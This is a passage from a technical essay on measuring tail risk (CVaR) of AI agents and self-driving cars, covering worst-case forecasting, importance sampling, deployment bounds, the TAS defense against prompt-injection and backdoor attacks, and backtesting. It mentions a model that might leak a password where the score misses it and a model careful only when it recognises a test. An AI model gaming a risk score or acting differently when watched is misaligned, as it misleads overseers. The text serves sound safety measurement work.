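and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, say, after testing 1,000.

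Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor of two-thirds each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of about 1.7%.

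Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances, using four Claude 3 and 3.5 models, since replaced by newer ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

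The chance that at least one of many answers is harmful can also be forecast. It can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Estimates accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release. They are much less adequate for a figure in dollars, because a tenfold error in the probability of a rare harm of fixed size is also a tenfold error in its CVaR. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model, but the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that counted useful instructions in any wording, the worst-prompt forecasts were typically off by a factor of about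 1.5. Jones and colleagues caution that a line fitted to ten scores is noisy, and that they didn't test what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method fails consistently. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

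They distinguish three causes of forecast error. Random noise in the positions of the top test scores tends to push the forecast up. If the real tail is curved instead of straight, the forecast can err in either direction. The most worrying error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that is riskier than the rest, because the line then describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low. A generalized Pareto fit to dollar losses has the same problem. If small losses come from mistyped orders and the largest from leaked customer records, a curve fitted to the mistyped orders contains no information about the leaks.

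### Training a model so that its worst case is easier to forecast

No forecaster can predict the scores on a kind of prompt missing from its sample if the common prompts carry no information about those scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

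A model could satisfy this objective by becoming predictably dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. In the main method, a score can influence training only when the change would lower that score, so the model should become more predictable by getting safer.

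In the first main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Attacks optimized against that model made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training that only minimized the risk lowered the worst-case risk about as much, but reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of less than six.

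In the second experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid with rare traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 under ordinary training for higher reward. A further statistical correction to the forecasts raised these factors to 52 and 26. On the toxic prompts, early attempts ruined the models' answers. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model, and it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

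Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly with artificial tasks. The training needs a deployment-sized set of scored tasks. A developer who has one could often estimate the tail from it directly, so the method makes most sense for someone who will need many later forecasts from small tests. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its answer, where it doesn't affect the score. When they checked for this by sampling longer answers from models with 4 billion parameters, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained model never did.

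### Making the harm more common and correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by drawing outputs from a version of the model that is more prone to the harm. To correct for this, it weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version.

Let p(r) be the probability that the ordinary model produces response r, and q(r) the probability that the harm-prone version does. Let h(r) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(r) changes nothing, so

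P(harm) = Σ p(r) h(r) = Σ q(r) × [p(r)/q(r)] × h(r)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the harm-prone version, with each response weighted by w(r) = p(r)/q(r). After drawing k responses from that version, the tester can estimate it by

estimate = (1/k) × Σ w(rᵢ) h(rᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average as long as the harm-prone version can produce every harmful response that the ordinary model can. The tester doesn't need to know in advance how common the harm is, because they can calculate the weight from the probabilities that both versions assign to the response.

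Suppose the thousand-run table gives the ordinary agent's true probabilities, and a harm-prone version produces each of the five loss levels equally often.

| Loss | Ordinary agent | Harm-prone version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 |
| $100,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 0.02 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 0.125 |
| $0 | 96% | 20% | 4.8 |

In 1,000 ordinary runs, the expected number of million-dollar losses is one, and the standard error of their estimated probability is as large as the probability. In 1,000 runs of the harm-prone version, the expected number is 200, and the standard error is 6% of the probability. Ordinary testing would need about 250,000 runs to get an equally precise estimate.

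That calculation assumes that every run with the same loss has the same weight. Suppose instead that million-dollar losses happen in two ways, each with a probability of 0.05% in ordinary use. The harm-prone version does the first in 20% of runs and the second in 0.01%. About 90% of tests with 1,000 runs would then contain no example of the second. Their estimates would look precise but be near 0.05%, half the true probability of a million-dollar loss. In nearly all the other tests, one run with a weight of 5 would raise the estimate to about 0.55%. The estimate is still right on average across tests.

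### Importance sampling on real models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harm a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. The single most likely answer was harmful for 0.3% to 16.6% of requests, depending on the model. At least one of the 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 17.9% to 99.5% of requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

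They then estimated the probability of harm for each request by importance sampling. The estimates generally agreed with those from the 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and made-up facts, and it helped most where these were rarest.

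The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. For Phi-4, one of the five models, this excluded 73% of requests. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling. An automated judge also classified which answers were harmful, and its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

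Rewording a request often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, even though the rewordings kept the meaning and weren't designed to get around the model's safeguards. A precise estimate for one wording therefore says little about what users will encounter. To deal with this, Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with a forecast across prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

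1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1 prompt in 1,000 has a probability of harm above 10%, a deployment of 5,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such prompt.

To test the forecast, they took 7,725 rewordings of 309 of the requests, estimated F from a random 30%, and predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' hundredfold extrapolation, because the test set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used to estimate F. If they split the data by individual rewording, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both sets in different words. Their more important advance was to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly had to estimate the probability of one fixed answer.

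### From a probability of harm to CVaR

Angell and colleagues score each answer as harmful or harmless, so their results are probabilities, and computing a CVaR from them also requires the size of the loss. If every harmful answer causes the same loss M and harm is rarer than the tail fraction α, CVaR is again the mean loss divided by α, or pM/α. Here p is the average probability of harm over prompts in the proportions that users send them, not the probability for the worst prompt. With an average of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of $100,000, CVaR95 is $200 and CVaR99.9 is $10,000.

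When losses vary, the tester can put the weights into Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula:

CVaR = the minimum over x of { x + (1/(αk)) × Σ w(rᵢ) × max(L(rᵢ) − x, 0) }

For the harm-prone version of the thousand-run agent, the minimum for CVaR99 is at x = $10,000. A million-dollar run contributes 0.005 × $990,000 = $4,950 to the sum, a $100,000 run contributes 0.02 × $90,000 = $1,800, and the others contribute nothing. Each of these two kinds of run makes up a fifth of the runs, so the average contribution is $1,350. Dividing by 0.01 and adding $10,000 gives $145,000, the same CVaR99 as before. With 1,000 runs, the estimate's standard error is about $6,100, compared with $100,500 for ordinary sampling.

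Nobody seems to have done this yet for a full agent, and it would be harder than for single answers. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step, so small differences build up. If each step's weight is randomly about 10% too high or too low, the weight after 100 steps is typically off by a factor of nearly three. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

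Importance sampling can also be dangerous, because the tester has to cause the harm many times. Schwarzer and Niekum chose to study extrapolation partly for this reason. Harmful text can stay on the tester's computer, but an agent that makes payments or deletes files needs a test environment it can't escape, especially when the tester has made it more likely to do damage.

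## From test results to deployment

So far, every estimate and upper limit applies only to the tasks in the agent's thousand-run test. Customers will bring a different mix of tasks, including some the tester never thought of, and a few customers will try to make the agent do harm. A test figure can carry over to deployment if the tester can state how these differences are limited.

### Changes in the mix of cases

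The easiest change to handle is one where some kinds of task become more common but the agent behaves the same way on each kind as it did in the test. In that case, if no tested case becomes more than 20 times as common, the dual representation implies that the agent's average loss per run in deployment is at most $30,500.

The deployment CVaR95 can exceed $30,500 because it averages the worst cases of the new mix. If no case becomes more than c times as common, the deployment CVaR at tail fraction α is at most the test CVaR at tail fraction α/c. If cases can become up to five times as common, the average loss can rise to the test's CVaR80 ($7,625), and CVaR95 can rise to the test's CVaR99 ($145,000). An operator who expects the mix to change should therefore look at smaller tail fractions in the test data.

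For a specialized customer, some cases can easily be more than 20 times as common as in the test. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 test runs were payment tasks, and they included the million-dollar run, the four $100,000 runs and 15 harmless ones. For a customer who uses the agent only for payments, these cases are 50 times as common as in the test. The average loss per run is then $1,400,000 / 20 = $70,000, more than twice the limit of $30,500. This customer would have seen the risk from a separate figure for payment tasks.

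Hostile users can choose which prompts to send and how often. Someone who finds the prompt behind the million-dollar run can send it every time, making that case 1,000 times as common and raising the average loss to $1,000,000. Attackers can also write prompts that no tester tried, and reweighting the test results can't account for those. Unless the test included determined attacks, the cap is the only safe figure for hostile use.

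Reweighting also fails if the agent behaves differently in the test than in use. A model that can recognize a test might be careful only there, and more runs of the same test would not reveal this. The difference can also have an ordinary cause, such as a simulated payment tool that never times out. The tester needs evidence from real use, or from tests that the model can't distinguish from it.

### Limiting the total gap

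A tester who can't list every change may still be able to limit their combined size. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, prove a bound for this situation. Suppose that, for every loss level, the chance of exceeding it is at most ε higher in deployment than in the test. If ε is smaller than the tail fraction α, then

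deployment CVaR ≤ (ε/α) × cap + (1 − ε/α) × test CVaR of the worst (α − ε) share

If ε is α or more, the bound is simply the cap.

The proof uses a distribution that is at least as bad as deployment at every loss level. This distribution is the test distribution with a share ε of the probability moved from the mildest outcomes to the cap. Its worst share α then consists of ε at the cap and the worst α − ε of the test outcomes, and the formula gives the average loss over this worst share.

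To apply the bound to the thousand-run agent, we treat its sample as exact and assume a gap of one percentage point. At the bound, the worst 5% of deployment runs consists of 1% with losses of $10,000,000 and another 4% matching the worst 40 test runs, which average $38,125. The deployment CVaR95 is therefore at most 0.2 × $10,000,000 + 0.8 × $38,125, or about $2.03 million, compared with $30,500 in the test.

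| Gap between test and deployment | Bound on CVaR95, cap of $10 million | Bound on CVaR95, cap of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,500 | $30,500 |
| 0.01 percentage points | $50,500 | $32,500 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $230,500 | $50,500 |
| 1 percentage point | $2.03 million | $230,500 |
| 5 percentage points or more | $10 million | $1 million |

With the $10 million cap, a gap of 1 in 6,600 is enough to double the figure, and a test of 1,000 runs is far too small to detect it. Deployment could also be much milder than the test. If the gap can be one percentage point in that direction, the lower bound is only $1,500, because the worst 1% of test outcomes might never happen in deployment.

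The theorem doesn't supply ε, but an operator can sometimes put an upper limit on it without any data on harm. If 99% of deployment runs are like the test and 1% are unfamiliar tasks, ε is at most one percentage point, however much harm the unfamiliar tasks cause. Suppose a reviewer checks 3,000 randomly chosen customer requests and finds a counterpart in the test for every one. Then, at 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of requests are unfamiliar, and the bound is $230,500. Deciding what counts as a counterpart is difficult, however, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

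These bounds still treat the sample as exact. Pariente and Indelman show that ε can also cover sampling error, and that the confidence-band limit of Thomas and Learned-Miller is a special case of their theorem. For 1,000 runs, that band allows 3.87 percentage points for sampling error. Adding one more point for deployment gives a limit of $9.76 million, which is almost the cap. Gaffke's method gives a much lower limit of $2.63 million. It replaces the $30,500 from the test with a limit of $630,000, and the one-point gap for deployment adds $2 million.

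The gap can also vary with the size of the loss. For example, software might require human approval for any action that could take a run's loss above $1,000,000. If the operator can justify a gap of 0.01 percentage points for losses above that amount and one percentage point for losses below it, the bound falls from $2.03 million to $248,500, again if we treat the sample as exact.

### Checking robots against simulators

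Roboticists face this problem whenever they design a robot in simulation. Akella and colleagues explain that designers use simplified models because detailed ones take too much computation. A planner that works in the simplified model may fail in a more detailed one or on the real robot, so it needs separate verification. In the approach the paper surveys, engineers score each complete trajectory, with higher scores for worse behavior such as coming closer to an obstacle, and check whether the tail risk of that score is below a set limit.

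Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply their bounds to a robot that plans by simulating many possible futures. The robot plans with a model that takes less compute than the full one and estimates the discrepancy between the two from sample trajectories. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the CVaR of each action's total cost under the full model. If one action's CVaR is between 20 and 30 and another's is between 35 and 50, the robot can discard the second action without evaluating it in full. In several planning problems, the bounds reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones and made the computation much faster.

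In that work, both models are computer programs, so the robot can sample from either. The gap between a simulator and real streets is much harder to measure. Even if the simulator's distribution were known exactly, an engineer using an equal-width confidence band would need about 1.5 million real runs to show that the gap is at most 0.1 percentage points. With that many runs, estimating CVaR from them directly would be simpler. I think the bound is most useful for comparing two simulators, or when something other than loss data limits the gap, such as a physical constraint or the share of unfamiliar tasks.

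### Agents that act in many steps

An agent's loss is the total over the whole run, and the tail figures for its steps don't add up to the tail figure for that total. In a run of 20 steps, each with an independent 0.4% chance of losing $100,000, CVaR95 is $8,000 for each step. These figures add up to $160,000, but CVaR95 for the run is about $106,000. The sum is too high because the worst outcomes of different steps mostly fall in different runs.

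Subadditivity guarantees that the sum of the steps' CVaRs is at least the CVaR of the whole run, but only if the tester measures each step as it occurs in complete runs. Testing each step from a clean start leaves out the effects of earlier mistakes. If a wrong account number in step 3 misdirects every later payment, the sum could be far below the true CVaR. Limits on single steps have a similar weakness, since an agent that never loses more than $1,000 in one step can still lose $100,000 in 100 steps.

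CVaR of the total can also rank plans inconsistently during a run, as Majumdar and Pavone pointed out. Akella and colleagues describe a condition called time consistency that rules this out. Under this condition, if two plans are identical until some later time, and one is certain to be rated at least as safe as the other at that time, it can't be rated riskier now.

Their remedy, applying the measure one step at a time from the end backwards, satisfies this condition and is called a nested risk measure. With C₀, C₁ and so on for the costs of successive steps, it has the form

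risk = ρ(C₀ + ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂ + …)))

The nested figure becomes very conservative in long runs. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of losing $1,000. Nested CVaR95 is $10,000, a loss that occurs only if all ten steps fail, with a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. CVaR95 of the total loss is about $2,250. The nested figure is therefore a poor choice for a report on finished runs, but it can suit software that decides at every step whether the agent may continue.

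### One risk budget for a whole run

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, designed software of this kind, called TAS. It gives each run a single risk budget, which all the steps share. Each step has a cost that combines a rule-based score with a semantic score for the action in its context. The rules check the tool's name and arguments, and look for personal data, secrets and outside targets. Before each step, TAS does the following:

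1. It samples several possible outputs of the proposed action and works out the cost of each.
2. It takes a weighted average of the highest costs, with more weight on the worst ones. This is a spectral measure restricted to the tail.
3. It compares the result with what remains of the budget. If the step fits, the agent proceeds. Otherwise TAS blocks the action and has the agent try another, and after several failures (three, for example) it ends the run with a fixed safe reply.

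A risky early step leaves less of the budget for later steps, so TAS can stop a run even when no single step looks alarming.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four models, since surpassed by newer ones, on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on tool-using agents. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded. In the last column, TAS uses a plain average of the sampled costs instead of the tail measure.

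| Where the attacker puts the instructions | No defense | Best rival defense | TAS | TAS with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% | 78.9% |
| In material the agent reads while working | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% | 46.8% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before (63.6% with TAS and 61.8% without it). TAS reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 85.2% to 35.2%. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9% without reducing the model's usefulness. Despite these improvements, nearly half of the attacks through the user's prompt still worked.

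Pan and colleagues conclude from the last column that an average can miss rare, costly failures. That may be right, but part of the difference could come from the plain average being less strict. The average of a set of costs is never higher than its tail average, so the plain average lets more steps through under the same budget. A fairer comparison would give the plain average a smaller budget, chosen so that both versions block the same number of harmless steps.

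The results also don't show how much TAS reduces the CVaR of actual losses, because an attack counts the same whether it leaks one address or empties an account. Pan and colleagues plot the tail of the costs, which is much lower with TAS than with rival defenses. But those costs come from the same scorer that TAS uses to block actions, so the plot would also miss any harm the scorer misses.

### Self-driving cars as a record of real use

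Deployment records avoid the gap between test and use, at least for conditions that have already occurred. Self-driving cars have the best such records, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and police reports allow a comparison with human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
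|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The usual 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the difference from human drivers is far too large to be due to chance.

Outside researchers have also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted only crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have reported them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026),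 this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles.

The comparison depends on adjusting for differences in driving conditions. The human injury benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human rates by where its own cars drive. This doesn't correct for every difference. For example, crashes are generally more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because it lacks human mileage data by time of day.

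Weighting cannot add conditions missing from the record. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it have no significant snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern, because the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is strong evidence about similar driving but weak evidence about driving in a snowy city or on a freeway at night.

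#### How many miles without a death

Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national one, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (three divided by the national rate).

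As human driving gets safer, a fleet must drive more miles to show that its death rate is no higher. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles without a death. Deaths in the fleet's own record also increase the required distance. At the 2025 human rate, a fleet would need about 431 million miles with one death and 572 million with two.

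A safe fleet can easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis, since it includes freeways and country roads.

Software updates cause another difficulty. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 273 million miles would take about 16 months, and the company would probably change the software many times in that period. Waymo combines all versions in its comparison, so the result is an average over past software rather than a measurement of the version now on the road.

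Simulation can provide some evidence sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their system. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This tests the system on the rare situations that kill people, much as a tester can restart an agent from a dangerous state. But the sample contains only crashes caused by humans, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

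### From crash rates to CVaR

Calculating a CVaR from published crash rates requires only two additions, a unit of exposure and a loss for each severity class. For example, one outcome could be 10,000 miles of driving, with a loss of $5,000,000 for a crash that causes a serious injury or death and $100,000 for any other injury crash. These amounts are invented, and the calculation ignores the small chance of two crashes in the same 10,000 miles.

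| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious injury or death | 0.011% | 0.21% |
| Chance of another injury crash | 0.66% | 3.56% |
| Mean loss | $1,200 | $14,100 |
| CVaR95 | $24,000 | $281,000 |
| CVaR99.9 | $642,000 | $5,000,000 |

CVaR95 is 20 times the mean in both columns because fewer than 5% of outcomes involve an injury. CVaR99.9 focuses on serious crashes, but Waymo's figure depends almost entirely on three of them. If there were 7.8 such crashes, the upper limit at 95% confidence, the figure would rise to about $1.5 million. The human figure equals the cost of one serious crash because such crashes fill the whole tail.

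The top class also combines very different harms. A crash that breaks one person's leg can count the same as one that kills a family. Better prices wouldn't solve this because, as Waymo explains, federal crash reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt.

Operators can therefore reasonably publish rates instead. Rates don't require a price on injuries, human data already comes in that form, and the confidence intervals are simple. Waymo's classes are also cumulative, such as "serious injury or worse". The company points out that a class for serious injuries alone could make a technology look safe if its crashes only killed people. Cumulative rates also help with tail figures because they give the chance of reaching each severity level. Readers who disagree about prices can then calculate CVaR with their own.

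Even rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. Waymo notes that police in the US reported 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

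### What incident reports can add

Most AI systems have nothing like Waymo's mileage record, but people may still publish reports when something goes wrong. Testers can use these reports to find kinds of failure that the test missed, and to replace their guesses about the cost of investigations, repairs and compensation with realistic figures. A reported loss above the assumed cap also proves that the cap was too low.

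Incident reports rarely show how often harm happens, because they don't count the uses that went well. The same problem occurs with self-driving cars. Of the crashes that were probably serious enough for a police report, IIHS attributed 50 to Cruise vehicles and 10 to Zoox vehicles, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo's mileage was available.

Crash comparisons also depend on reporting thresholds. The institute started with 736 crashes in which automation was engaged and judged that only 22% likely met the threshold for a police report. Comparing all 736 with human crashes from police records would have made the automated vehicles look more than four times as dangerous as they were.

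Voluntary reports are also selective, which affects different figures in different ways. Suppose customers use the agent from the thousand-run test a million times, losses occur in the same proportions as in the test, and larger losses are more likely to become public.

| Loss | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| $100,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
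| $10,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| $1,000 | 25,000 | 1% | 250 |

Only 9% of incidents appear in the reports. The average reported loss is about $303,000, eight times the true average of $38,125 per incident. Yet the reported incidents account for 72% of all the damage. An analyst who knows there were a million runs, and counts every run without a report as harmless, would get a CVaR95 of $22,100 instead of $30,500. The tail figure is less distorted than the incident count because most unreported incidents caused small losses.

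This works only if the largest losses become public and the analyst knows the number of runs. If companies hid 90% of the million-dollar losses, the estimate of CVaR95 would fall from $22,100 to about $6,100. If every loss were public but the analyst wrongly believed that there had been ten million runs, the estimate would be $2,210. An operator could prevent both errors by publishing the total number of runs and every loss above a fixed amount, including those it settled privately.

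## Checking and comparing reported figures

If an operator publishes its losses after deployment, outsiders can check the tail figure it reported beforehand. Banks call this a backtest. It is simple for VaR and harder for CVaR, and it misses some ways to make a figure look good.

### Counting the runs above VaR

Suppose the developer of the thousand-run agent reports a VaR99 of $10,000. If that is right, at most 1% of later runs cost more than $10,000, so an auditor who looks at 2,000 later runs should expect at most 20. Suppose there are 35. If every run independently has a 1% chance of exceeding VaR, the probability of 35 or more exceedances is

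P(X ≥ 35) = the sum, over k from 35 to 2,000, of C(2000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(2000 − k) ≈ 0.0014

or about 1 in 700. The reported VaR99 is almost certainly too low.

The auditor must count only runs that cost more than $10,000. In the original test, 1.5% of runs cost $10,000 or more, so including runs at exactly $10,000 would give about 30 exceedances even if nothing had changed, and a correct figure would fail the auditor's test more often than not.

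A failed test doesn't show that the developer cheated. If losses can take any value and the developer honestly calculated VaR99 from 1,000 runs, sampling error alone would produce 35 or more exceedances in about 7% of cases. The binomial calculation also assumes that exceedances are independent, but a single bad update could cause all 35. Acerbi and Szekely (2014) note in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that risk managers usually look for such clusters by eye.

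Like VaR itself, the count ignores how large the losses were.

### Why no scoring rule works for CVaR alone

One way to compare reported figures is with a scoring rule, which gives each figure a penalty based on how it compares with the loss that followed. A good rule gives the correct figure the lowest average penalty. Squared error does this for the mean. For VaR95, the penalty is 0.05 times the gap between the figure and the loss when the figure is above the loss, and 0.95 times the gap when it is below. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a rule exists for it.

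Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved that CVaR is not elicitable. The proof uses the fact that two distributions can have the same CVaR while a mixture of them has a different one. Suppose that on each task one agent has a 10% chance of losing $10,000 and another has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. Both have a CVaR95 of $10,000. If a coin toss decides which agent handles each task, the pair has a 0.5% chance of losing $50,000 and a 5% chance of losing $10,000, so its CVaR95 is $14,000.

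Suppose some rule always gave the true CVaR the lowest average penalty. For each agent separately, a report of $10,000 would then get a lower average penalty than a report of $14,000. The average penalty for the mixture is the average of the two agents' penalties, so $10,000 would also get the lower penalty for the mixture. But the mixture's true CVaR is $14,000, so no such rule can exist.

The proof requires at least one agent that does harm with probability greater than the tail fraction α. If everyone agrees that the probability of harm is below α, CVaR equals the mean harm divided by α, so an auditor can multiply the reported CVaR by α and score the result as a forecast of the mean.

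### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

Gneiting's result led many people to conclude that backtesting CVaR was impossible. When the Basel Committee proposed in 2013 to base capital requirements on CVaR, it kept VaR for the backtests.

Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, then proved that a scoring rule does exist for VaR and CVaR as a pair. A simple rule of this type, for positive CVaR figures, is

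score = ( v + max(L − v, 0) / α ) / e + ln e

where v is the reported VaR, e is the reported CVaR and L is the loss in a later run. Lower scores are better. Over many runs, the part in large brackets averages to the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula, with v as the trial threshold. For any v, the best e is equal to that average, and the score is then one plus its logarithm. The best v is therefore the one that makes the average smallest, which is VaR, and the average at that point is CVaR.

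If the thousand-run table gives the true probabilities, reporting a VaR95 of $0 and a CVaR95 of $30,500 scores 11.33 on average. Halving the CVaR figure raises the average score to 11.63 and doubling it raises the score to 11.52, so this rule penalizes understating CVaR by a given factor more than overstating it by the same factor.

These scores can only rank reports about the same runs, because a mild agent gets a lower score than a dangerous one even if its developer's figures are less accurate. To compare the harm of two agents, a reader needs intervals for both figures, or tiers like those in SHARP.

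Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, propose comparing a bank's figures with those from a standard method. The test divides the difference between the two average scores by its standard error. A regulator can accept the bank's figures unless they are clearly worse than the standard ones, or only if they are clearly better. The second policy puts the burden of proof on the bank, as drug regulators put it on the maker of a new medicine.

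In another simulation, a bank reported the same figures every day, although a standard method could have produced better ones using daily information. Traditional backtests tended to accept the cruder figures. Similarly, an AI developer that reports one figure for all tasks could pass a backtest, even though separate figures would show that payment tasks are much riskier.

### Testing CVaR directly

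Acerbi and Szekely argue that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one. They give three tests for CVaR. The most practical one compares the total loss in the tail with the total that the reported figures predict:

Z = 1 − (sum of later losses above VaR) / (number of runs × α × CVaR)

Z is zero on average if the figures are right, and negative if they understate the risk. When losses can tie at VaR, runs with that loss get partial weight, as they do in CVaR. The weight is one half for the thousand-run agent's VaR99.

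Suppose the developer reports a VaR99 of $10,000 and a CVaR99 of $145,000. Over 2,000 runs, the predicted tail total is 2,000 × 0.01 × $145,000 = $2.9 million. Each case below also includes 20 runs that cost exactly $10,000. Counted at half weight, these runs add $100,000 to the total.

| Later losses above $10,000 | Exceedances | Tail total | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of $1,000,000 and 8 of $100,000 | 10 | $2.9 million | 0 |
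| 35 of $100,000 | 35 | $3.6 million | −0.24 |
| 6 of $1,000,000 and 4 of $100,000 | 10 | $6.5 million | −1.24 |

If the developer's loss table is right, Z falls below about −0.9 in 5% of tests. The 35 losses of $100,000 therefore fail the VaR count but pass the CVaR test. Passing the CVaR test is reasonable because the worst 20 runs average $100,000, which is less than the reported CVaR. The six losses of $1 million pass the VaR count but fail the CVaR test.

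Acerbi and Szekely found that, for 250 daily results and a tail fraction of 2.5%, a threshold of −0.7 gives a false alarm rate of about 5% across many typical distributions of returns. An auditor can't simply reuse that threshold for an AI agent. The agent's threshold of −0.9 comes from its own loss table, so the developer has to publish the table along with the two figures.

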